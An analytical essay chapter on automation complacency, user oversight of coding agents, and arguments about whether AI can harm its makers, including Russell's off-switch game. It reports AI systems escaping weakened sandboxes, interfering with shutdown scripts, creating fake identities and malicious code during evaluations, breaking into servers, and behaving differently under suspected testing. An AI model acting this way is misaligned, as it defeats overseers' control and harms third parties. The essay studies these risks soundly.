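Knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because experts with the same training can disagree depending on where they work. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic found that toxicologists were less worried about chemicals than the public was, as you would expect if knowledge reduced worry. But they also found that toxicologists employed by industry were less worried than those in universities and government. The industry toxicologists may have taken their jobs because they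 already thought chemicals were safe, or changed their minds once they were there. They may also have known more about their employers' products, but that would be a weak reason to think better of chemicals in general.

An expert's field also affects how much risk they see. In 1993 Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported that biologists and other life scientists saw more risk in nuclear waste than physicists and engineers did. The dispute over leaded petrol divided people in a similar way, with many of the critics of GM's engine experts coming from fields that dealt with poisons. One critic, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, had turned down an offer to study the additive for GM because he wanted more freedom. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction of April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone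 would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Kehoe also knew a great deal about lead in the human body, but he was wrong about the danger for 40 years while Ethyl paid him.

Knowledge therefore probably explains some of the gap between experts and the public, but much less of the disagreement among experts. The most useful opinions should come from people who understand how a technology could cause harm and don't earn their living from that technology. But their existing views may also have influenced their choice of work. Someone who already thinks lead is dangerous is more likely to spend a career studying lead poisoning, and someone who already fears AI is more likely to become an AI safety researcher. Alarm among specialists may partly reflect who joined the field, just as confidence within an industry does.

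## How users stop checking systems that usually work

Most people who rely on a machine neither built it nor study it for a living. They learn how far to trust it by using it. Once they see that it usually works, they tend to watch it less, which psychologists call automation complacency.

Checking a system less can make it look more reliable, which encourages people to check it even less. Suppose a clerk uses an AI program to draft letters, and 2 letters in every 100 contain a serious mistake. At first she reads every letter and spots nine mistakes in ten, so she finds 1.8 per 100 letters. The program seems good, so she starts reading only half of the letters. She now finds 0.9 mistakes per 100, and the program seems twice as good as before. If that persuades her to read one letter in ten, she will find one mistake in about 560 letters and learn about the rest when customers complain, although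 the program is as unreliable as ever. She could avoid the error by dividing the mistakes she finds by the number of letters she reads, rather than by the number the program drafts.

### A simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine failed to detect some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice themselves.

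For some participants, the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either about 88 percent or about 56 percent. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with a changing one. Overall, they caught about a third of these malfunctions, while people with a changing routine caught about four in five. A routine that misses nearly half of all malfunctions hardly deserves trust, so people seem to have relaxed more because of its consistency than its accuracy.

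When people had only the monitoring to do, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automatic routine's reliability varied. In 1989 other researchers looked for complacency in people watching a simulated air traffic display with a computer's help and found none, probably because those people also had no other task. So people can watch an automatic system well for half an hour, but they stop when another task needs their hands and eyes and the automatic one seems not to.

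Pilots in a real cockpit might monitor automation more or less closely than participants did in the simulator. The simulated automation failed many times in a session, while a real autopilot may go years without a serious failure, so pilots get far fewer reminders to keep checking. But pilots could die if they miss a failure, and the participants could not, which may make pilots more careful.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice could not overcome it. The review also found automation bias, in which people follow a computer's bad advice or fail to act because it gave no warning, in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias. Some kinds of training may still help a little. In a 2008 experiment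 by Manzey and two colleagues, people who had experienced automation failures during training checked the automation more afterwards, but still not completely.

### Drivers who let the car steer

A car with partial automation steers and keeps its distance from the car in front. The driver's job is to watch the road and be ready to take over, which leaves plenty of time for other things. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, worked with MIT to film people who borrowed such cars for a month.

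Ten drivers in an IIHS study drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist. At first they were about as attentive with the system as without it. By the end of the month, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020), they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS corrected both figures after finding errors in how its staff had coded the video. The second figure sounds worse than it is, because drivers rarely took both hands off the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed three groups of Volvo drivers and found that none had both hands off the wheel for even 1 percent of their highway driving.

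Those three groups contained 29 drivers in all. Every group ate, groomed or handled a phone more when using Pilot Assist than when driving unaided. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, as we would expect if complacency grows with experience. The third was distracted more than 30 percent of the time from the start. Its members drove after Volvo had updated the software, and the researchers had recruited them by a different rule. Their training also stressed the system's benefits, while the first two groups' training stressed its limits. With nine or ten people in each group, we can't tell which of these differences mattered. Some drivers may also have switched the system on because they already wanted to use their phone, in which case it gave them an opportunity rather than making them careless.

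To keep drivers attentive, Tesla's Autopilot reminded them to put a slight turning force on the wheel, though the wheel sensor couldn't detect whether they were watching the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people new to Autopilot who drove about 12,000 miles with it on. They triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles, and about half of these came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders became 26 percent more frequent per mile, but warnings that escalated because the driver was slow to respond fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned how long they could wait and how little they had to do. They also looked away and let go of the wheel more around the time of each reminder.

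IIHS did not measure whether any of this caused crashes. The best evidence that it can is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of two crashes in early 2024, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but still requires them to watch the road. In San Antonio, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at 74 miles per hour (33 metres per second) and killed the Honda's driver. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that the Ford's driver had been looking at the car's display screen, and that neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved.

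The second crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The NTSB attributed it to a driver who was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, and traced the distraction to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Ford, whose system had let the driver go about 27 miles per hour over the limit through roadworks. A drunk driver with a phone might well have crashed in any car, so the San Antonio crash is a better example of complacency, though people also look at screens in cars without automated steering. The investigation shows how a driver's inattention and a system's limits can combine to cause a death, but two crashes can't show how much partial automation raises or lowers the death rate.

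### Whether safeguards invite more risk

A related idea is risk compensation, the claim that people who know they are better protected choose to take more risk, offsetting some or all of the protection. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved no lives on balance, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians.

Risk compensation does not necessarily involve a mistake. A driver who goes faster after getting better brakes may judge the risk correctly and prefer to arrive sooner. Risk compensation also has to be very strong to cancel the benefit of a good safeguard. If new brakes halve the chance of a crash for a given way of driving, and drivers respond by driving 40 percent more dangerously, the new risk is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 of the old one. They would have to drive twice as dangerously to lose the whole benefit.

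Drivers sometimes take enough extra risk to cancel the benefit of a safety device. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as taxis without them, and the drivers who had the brakes drove more aggressively. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws had reduced deaths among people in cars, with no clear rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Reagan and colleagues cite many studies in which cars that warn of a collision or brake to avoid one crash significantly less often than cars without such systems. Any extra risks their drivers take do not cancel the benefit.

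Drivers who use adaptive cruise control, which adjusts their speed to the car in front, keep longer gaps and brake more gently, but they also do more things unrelated to driving, such as using their phones. This may be because the system does part of the driving throughout the trip, whereas automatic emergency braking acts only just before a crash and leaves the driver as busy as before.

### Cars that may have earned trust

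It is sometimes reasonable not to monitor a machine. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and a passenger who reads a novel in one is not complacent, because nobody has asked her to monitor the car. Whether it is wise to ride in one is a separate question, which depends on how often the taxis crash.

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had.

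This is Waymo's analysis of its own product. People don't report all of their crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32 percent go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The human figures leave out freeways. Also, 271 million miles are too few to usefully compare deaths alone, since the US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles and we would expect only about three over that distance.

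IIHS has independently checked part of Waymo's crash record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer that caused an injury. The results by city ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS still had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other driverless car companies do not publish theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

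Partial automation has no safety record comparable to Waymo's. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown a safety benefit from adding lane-centering to cruise control. People who see Waymo's figures and relax in a car that needs supervision are relying on a different system's record.

### Approving what a coding agent does

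Programmers now supervise AI agents much as drivers supervise partial automation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. In early 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default, though users could tell it to proceed without asking.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of an AI agent's actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the rise partly reflects who stayed. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to intervening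 when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32 percent of cases. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can interrupt often for these reasons and still overlook a command that deletes the wrong files.

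Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. The same users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they evidently read some of what they were shown.

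To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an AI agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

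The drop from 17 to 5 percent looks like the complacency loop, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. A simpler explanation for the low starting figure is that the testers had little to lose, because they knew they were in a study and were working on a computer and a project that weren't theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these requests. People guarding their own work would probably do better, but they would have to do several times better to catch even half.

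Another maker of coding agents describes the same habit. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak, who were also introducing an automated reviewer, write that after enough repeated requests "people stop reading carefully". Independent evidence is thinner. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 programmers work with AI for an hour each and judged that nearly half of the programmers' actions showed some bias, such as a preference for whatever the AI had suggested. They did not measure how many of the AI's errors the programmers missed. The programmers later undid or discarded 29 percent of the actions that involved AI, so they were finding some mistakes.

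### How much checking is enough

People often call somebody complacent only after an accident. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because nobody can look at everything at once. A pilot with six instruments should look least often at the most reliable one, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show that he was complacent, investigators would have to establish how often he should have looked and show that he looked less often. By this test, Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people monitored an automated routine less well when its reliability stayed constant, but did not show that they monitored it too little.

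A programmer could set such a standard by comparing the cost of a check with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that reading a command properly takes 30 seconds, and that a reader catches half of the dangerous ones. If a bad command would cost an hour's work, or 3,600 seconds, the average saving from a check is

0.0001 × 0.5 × 3,600 = 0.18 seconds.

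Suppose a programmer needs 30 seconds to check a command before approving it, and one command in 20,000 is bad. If the damage would take an hour to repair, checking saves an average of 0.18 seconds per command, which doesn't justify the time. If a bad command would erase a database that took 10,000 hours to build, the average saving is 1,800 seconds, and a programmer who skips the check is complacent. The time spent checking equals the average time saved when the damage would take about 167 hours to repair. Someone who approves nearly everything without reading it may therefore be using his time well on a practice project but be reckless when working on a hospital's records.

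Manufacturers of cars with partial automation tell drivers to watch the road all the time, because the systems can miss things such as a stopped car. A driver looking at a screen at 74 miles per hour fails to meet this standard, whether or not there is a crash. It is less clear whether people can pay constant attention at all, given how drivers behaved in the simulator and the Volvos.

Employers can also make their own standards impossible to meet. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, imagines a software company whose programmers use AI to write much more code than before. Managers come to expect the extra output, so the programmers skim code they once read. When a fault gets through, people who never had to do the work conclude that "the developer should have caught that in code review". The example illustrates a pattern that safety researchers had described in other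 industries, but because it is invented, it is not evidence of how often the pattern occurs. Calling this complacency would obscure the cause, because the programmers may know they are checking too little but have to keep up with the output their managers expect.

One way to make the standard achievable is to check only the actions that could do lasting harm. Claude estimated that only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible in a sample of nearly a million taken by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. At that rate, a person supervising 1,000 actions would have to study about 8. The person would still have to recognize those 8, and most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command that was on their screen.

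## The arguments that AI cannot kill the people who make it

Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands without reading them have usually found the agent reliable. Some AI experts expect AI to stay safe for reasons that don't depend on how it has behaved so far, such as that people can always switch it off or that a machine has no wish to hurt anybody. Some of these reasons only restate the assumption that people control what they make, while others would be good reasons no matter who made the machine.

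### A survey of 111 AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. 35 percent agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, and 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. Both statements are close to the assumption that AI cannot kill the people who make it, so around a third of the experts seem to hold some version of that assumption.

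But 77 percent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 12 percent agreed with this and also trusted the off switch, since 35 and 77 add up to 112. That group may have been thinking of other dangers, such as criminals using AI.

Field also asked how well the experts knew some terms from AI safety research. One was scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew this term well or fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Another was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the experts familiar with it, 29 percent expected AIs to remain tools without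 goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing this research than from disagreeing with it. The survey can't establish that, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. A few safety researchers may also account for much of the gap. The published percentages imply there were only about eight, and their average answer on turning AIs off was close to the strongest possible disagreement. Suppose 20 experts knew the term scalable oversight and 3 of them (15 percent) trusted the off switch. If eight of the 20 were safety researchers who all distrusted it, then 3 of the other 12 (25 percent) trusted it, and the gap with the 41 percent would shrink from 26 points to 16.

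The survey included a small experiment that bears on why people are sceptical. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, we might expect a warning to have more effect, although people can't learn much about a field in five minutes.

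Only about 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply. If so, a larger share of experts believe that people can always turn AIs off than the survey found. Most of the safety researchers also came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work, which would bias the results in the same direction. About 14 participants worked in industry, the group closest to the people who build AI. They agreed more than the academics did that AIs will be tools, and slightly less that people can always turn them off, but 14 people are too few to show what builders think.

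### Optimists on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied how people reason about AI risk, using interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used language models to identify each guest's conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, in 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival), 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic.

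The optimists argued mainly that AI progress is gradual and that people design AI. Ten guests saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Six of the optimistic arguments held that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, because engineers, not evolution, shape it. By contrast, 12 guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no room for people.

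When Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements were about forecasts or causes, and only 11 percent were about values. Better evidence could therefore settle much of the argument, which would be harder if the disagreements were mainly about values. The counts don't show how common each view is, because one host chose the guests. For about three-quarters of all the conclusions in the study, the language models also had to supply premises that guests left unstated, and a guest might not recognise the resulting argument.

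One way to test whether an argument depends on the assumption is to ask whether it would reassure engineers about an AI system they found in a crashed spacecraft, along with full records of its training. If it would, its reason for safety does not depend on who made the system. Otherwise, the argument amounts to saying that AI is safe because people made it.

### The claim that AI is a tool and wants nothing

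In "AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argued that AI is a harmless tool, "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He also wrote that AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone because it isn't alive, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). His firm invests in technology companies, which gives him a reason to favour this conclusion but doesn't make it wrong.

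The remark about ownership would not reassure anyone about a machine from another planet. It also assumes that people will stay in control, which is the point in dispute. OceanGate's founder was piloting the company's own submersible, the Titan, when it imploded and killed him.

The claim that AI wants nothing is a better argument, because it could also be true of a machine built by aliens. AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes Andreessen calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being shaped by billions of years of evolution. People tend to attribute feelings to machines that answer them in fluent sentences. A language model has no body to feed or children to protect, and on this view, people who fear its ambitions are mistakenly attributing motives to it.

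A machine can do harm without wanting anything, like the bottle factory that Wiener described in his 1960 exchange with Samuel. A chess program doesn't want to win in the way a person does, but it still takes an undefended queen because it picks moves by where they lead. An AI agent also picks actions that lead towards finishing its task, and its lack of feelings doesn't make a harmful action any less harmful. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 did so without being alive.

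Part of the argument still holds, because a machine without wants does nothing until someone gives it a task. This is reassuring about a chatbot that answers one question and stops, but less so about agents that people leave to work for hours on a broad task, because those agents choose many of the steps themselves.

### Drives from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* gives a more careful version of the argument by explaining where ambition comes from. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and points out that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans got many of their goals from natural selection, which favoured ancestors who beat their rivals and gathered resources. People therefore find it natural that an intelligent creature would want power, but in Pinker's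 view that desire comes from human evolution rather than from intelligence itself.

Engineers don't need to give an intelligent machine ambition. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued much the same. Many machines perform well without ambition, including programs that can predict the shapes of proteins better than any biologist.

This argument depends on the process that shaped the machine's goals, whoever ran it. But the training of modern AI systems resembles evolution more than the word "design" suggests. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not anybody intended it, so if deceiving a grader earns a high score, training will reward deception. Language models also learn from human writing, which describes human ambitions in detail. This doesn't mean that training must produce a drive for power, but developers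 cannot rule one out just because they did not put it in.

Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is also less reassuring than he thinks. If intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, a very capable system doesn't have to care about people any more than it has to seek power.

He then considers the fear that an AI system would follow an instruction too literally, for example by flooding a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such stories self-refuting because they assume that a machine clever enough to rearrange the world would fail to understand what people meant, and that engineers gifted enough to build it would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

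The point about understanding has proved right so far, since language models usually grasp what people mean. But understanding an instruction is different from following it. A student who cheats in an exam knows that the teacher wanted to find out what he had learned. An AI system could likewise accurately represent what its developers intended and still do what training rewarded instead.

Pinker also observed that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the laboratory. That was true in 2019, but the break-in at Hugging Face makes it much less reassuring.

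### The off switch and the coffee robot

Even a machine with dangerous aims would need electricity, and people can cut the power lines to the data centres where AI systems run. Pinker adds that without human cooperation an AI system would be an "impotent brain in a vat", because it would depend on people to make its processors and keep them running. The argument about electricity would also apply to the crashed spacecraft, if the engineers knew how to cut its power.

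Wiener's objection still applies: a switch is useless to someone who does not know when to use it. If hospitals and banks came to rely on an AI system, its owners would also hesitate to shut it down on a suspicion. A system that had copied itself to other computers would keep running after somebody unplugged the first one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a machine may have a reason to interfere with its off switch. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, it has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Suppose the robot has a 95 percent chance of getting the coffee if nobody interferes, and a 2 percent chance of being switched off first. With the switch working, its chance of success is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. If it disables the switch, the chance rises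 to 0.95. A robot that always takes the action most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch.

The result would be the same if the goal were making paperclips or curing cancer, because the calculation does not depend on coffee. Russell's argument answers the point about evolution. Nobody has to give the machine a survival instinct, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

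However, the calculation left out the risks of disabling a switch. The robot might break something, or its owner might notice and stop it for good. If tampering has a 5 percent chance of ruining the errand, the chance of success falls to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the robot does better to leave the switch alone. In general, tampering helps only if it is less likely to ruin the task than somebody is to use the switch. This is a good objection for a coffee robot, but it gets weaker as machines become more skilful, because tampering becomes less risky, and as their tasks get longer, because people have more time to step in.

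Critics also doubt that real AI systems will choose their actions this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that training an agent to maximise a single score over a long period can go wrong. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle the same targets for points and never finish the race. But they expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. The boat's failure was harmless, and its designers could see it at once. A more capable agent might achieve what its designers wanted but cause harm along the way, which would be harder to spot.

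LeCun replied to Russell in a 2019 debate that only very foolish engineers would build a powerful machine without adding safeguards to its objective. Russell agrees that a different objective could solve the problem, and with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues he worked out an example, the off-switch game. In this game the machine's goal is to give a person what she wants, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose a planned action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30 percent chance of costing her 10. The average results are then:

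- The machine goes ahead regardless: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- The machine lets her decide, and she switches it off if the action is bad: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The machine does better by leaving the switch alone only if the person's judgement is good enough. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the average when she decides is 7 − 10*e*, which drops below 4 once she is wrong more than 30 percent of the time. At that point even a machine built only to help her would do better to ignore her. This is a real difficulty, because most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to stop a dangerous command. The machine must also be unsure what she wants, since it would gain nothing by waiting if it were certain. Nobody yet knows how to train a large AI system to have exactly this goal.

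In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models had interfered with a shutdown script, which let them finish a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that models stopped interfering when the instructions stated plainly that the shutdown took priority. They thought ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did. This finding is compatible with Russell's argument, because his coffee robot has no instinct for self-preservation either. But it also suggests that clear instructions can solve the problem in simple cases.

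### What AI models did in tests in 2026

Tests of more capable models give evidence both for and against these arguments. Developers often test a model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

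This drop of more than twelvefold suggests that developers can eliminate much of this behaviour. Another recent Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a similar rate of 3.3 percent, so the low rate was not unique to one model. Even at 3.1 percent, however, an agent with 100 independent opportunities like those in the test would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.969<sup>100</sup>) of taking at least one. The real figure should be much lower, because developers do not normally weaken their sandboxes on purpose.

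Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested.

Mythos 5 had already caused trouble outside the laboratory. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a public site where programmers share their work. Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

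Anthropic's account of a later version, Mythos 5.1, is more reassuring. The company found lapses in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and judged that they served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own. It found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. However, an outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, which Anthropic rated as low severity. The model was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

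Anthropic was judging its own product, but if it is right about these lapses, Pinker and Andreessen can fairly say that the model showed no sign of a will to power. The evidence also fits Russell's argument, which implies that machines will overstep their limits to finish ordinary tasks. These results concern whether models stay within limits, and are only indirect evidence about whether an AI system could kill anyone.

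### Gradual progress and ordinary safeguards

LeCun expects such problems to stay manageable because AI will improve gradually and people will develop countermeasures along the way, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. In the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he predicted that an AI system trying to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, much as junk email has to get past a filter.

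Narayanan and Kapoor develop this view in more detail. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but think that people can stop capable systems from gaining much power. Before a new method changes the world, companies have to turn it into products, customers have to adopt them, and industries have to reorganise around them. With electricity and computers this took decades. During that time a system has to perform well in minor jobs before anybody trusts it with major ones. A robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

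Engineers already have many safeguards. They can give a program access only to what it needs, install cut-outs that stop it when it crosses a safety limit, and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on a person approving every action, because they expect that to turn into rubber-stamping. They also think carelessness is often bad for business. The driverless car maker Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety results in the industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

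Of the four arguments, this one relies least on the assumption that the technologies people build cannot kill them. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they expect that staying in control will take work. Every safeguard they list would also help with the machine from the spacecraft.

*AI as Normal Technology* is weakest where it infers from AI's slow effects that people can control it. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the paper moves too quickly from the premise that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is a normal technology. Even a normal technology can spread slowly and still cause harm before safeguards are in place. Leaded petrol did its damage over decades, and the American government took about fifty years to start phasing it out.

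AI can also cause harm before organizations adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the economy but thinks AI is abnormal because it can develop dangers that even its developers did not expect. Their concession about attackers also applies to AI agents that misbehave during testing. The break-in at Hugging Face and the malicious code on GitHub both happened during evaluations, which are supposed to test a system without hurting anyone.

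A system could also pass its early tests by behaving well only when people are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an important engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. These methods help, but developers can still read only part of what happens inside a model, and a passed test is weaker evidence of safety if the model had picked up signs that it was being tested.

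Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They use "speculative" to mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. A risk that is speculative in this sense can still deserve urgent attention, as the asteroid did.

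Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, and they admit that a very large company could "take down civilization with it" before its carelessness put it out of business. They also say that regulators could be too late if people adopted AI very quickly for important work, which they had not seen as of April 2025. The switch to automated checks in Anthropic's coding agent by 2026 looks like quick adoption, although such checks are also among the safeguards they recommend.

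The case for gradual progress is strongest if small failures come before large ones. Pinker notes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the early twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. They could learn from them because each accident left nearly everybody alive. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Koçak and colleagues contrast with LeCun, argues that an existential catastrophe would give people no second chance. AI's failures so far have been small enough to learn from, and the sandbox results suggest that Anthropic learned from some of them. But slow progress doesn't guarantee that the next danger will first appear in a mild form that developers notice in time.

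## How beliefs about safety enter decisions to build and release AI

Nobody can prove that a new AI system will never cause a disaster, so the company that builds it has to decide how much risk to accept. A company that underestimates the risk can make the wrong decision even if its intentions are good and its arithmetic is correct.

### A simple rule for going ahead

Suppose a project will bring a benefit *B* if it goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in disaster, and the chance of disaster is *p*. On average, going ahead is worth

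(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

This is positive if *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *L*). If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent.

Now suppose the true chance of disaster is 5 percent but the builder estimates it at 0.5 percent. Counting the benefit as 1 and the loss from a disaster as 99, the builder expects 0.995 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.5 and goes ahead. The true expected value is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, so the builder should have stopped. The same tenfold mistake would not change the decision if the true chance were 0.05 percent, because both figures would then be below the 1 percent limit.

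The rule leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the chance of disaster is 0.8 percent today, and a year's delay would halve it but reduce the benefit by a tenth. Going ahead now is worth 0.992 − 0.008 × 99 = 0.2 on average, while waiting is worth 0.996 × 0.9 − 0.004 × 99 = 0.5. Waiting is better for the builder, even though the risk is already below the limit.

It also leaves out whether people can recover from a mistake. A company that holds back a model can release it next month, but nobody can undo a disaster that kills everyone. Small risks add up across releases. If a company releases twenty models, each with a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, every release stays under the 1 percent limit, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent (1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>). If the first disaster would end all later projects, *L* has to include everything those projects would have brought,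 which lowers the limit.

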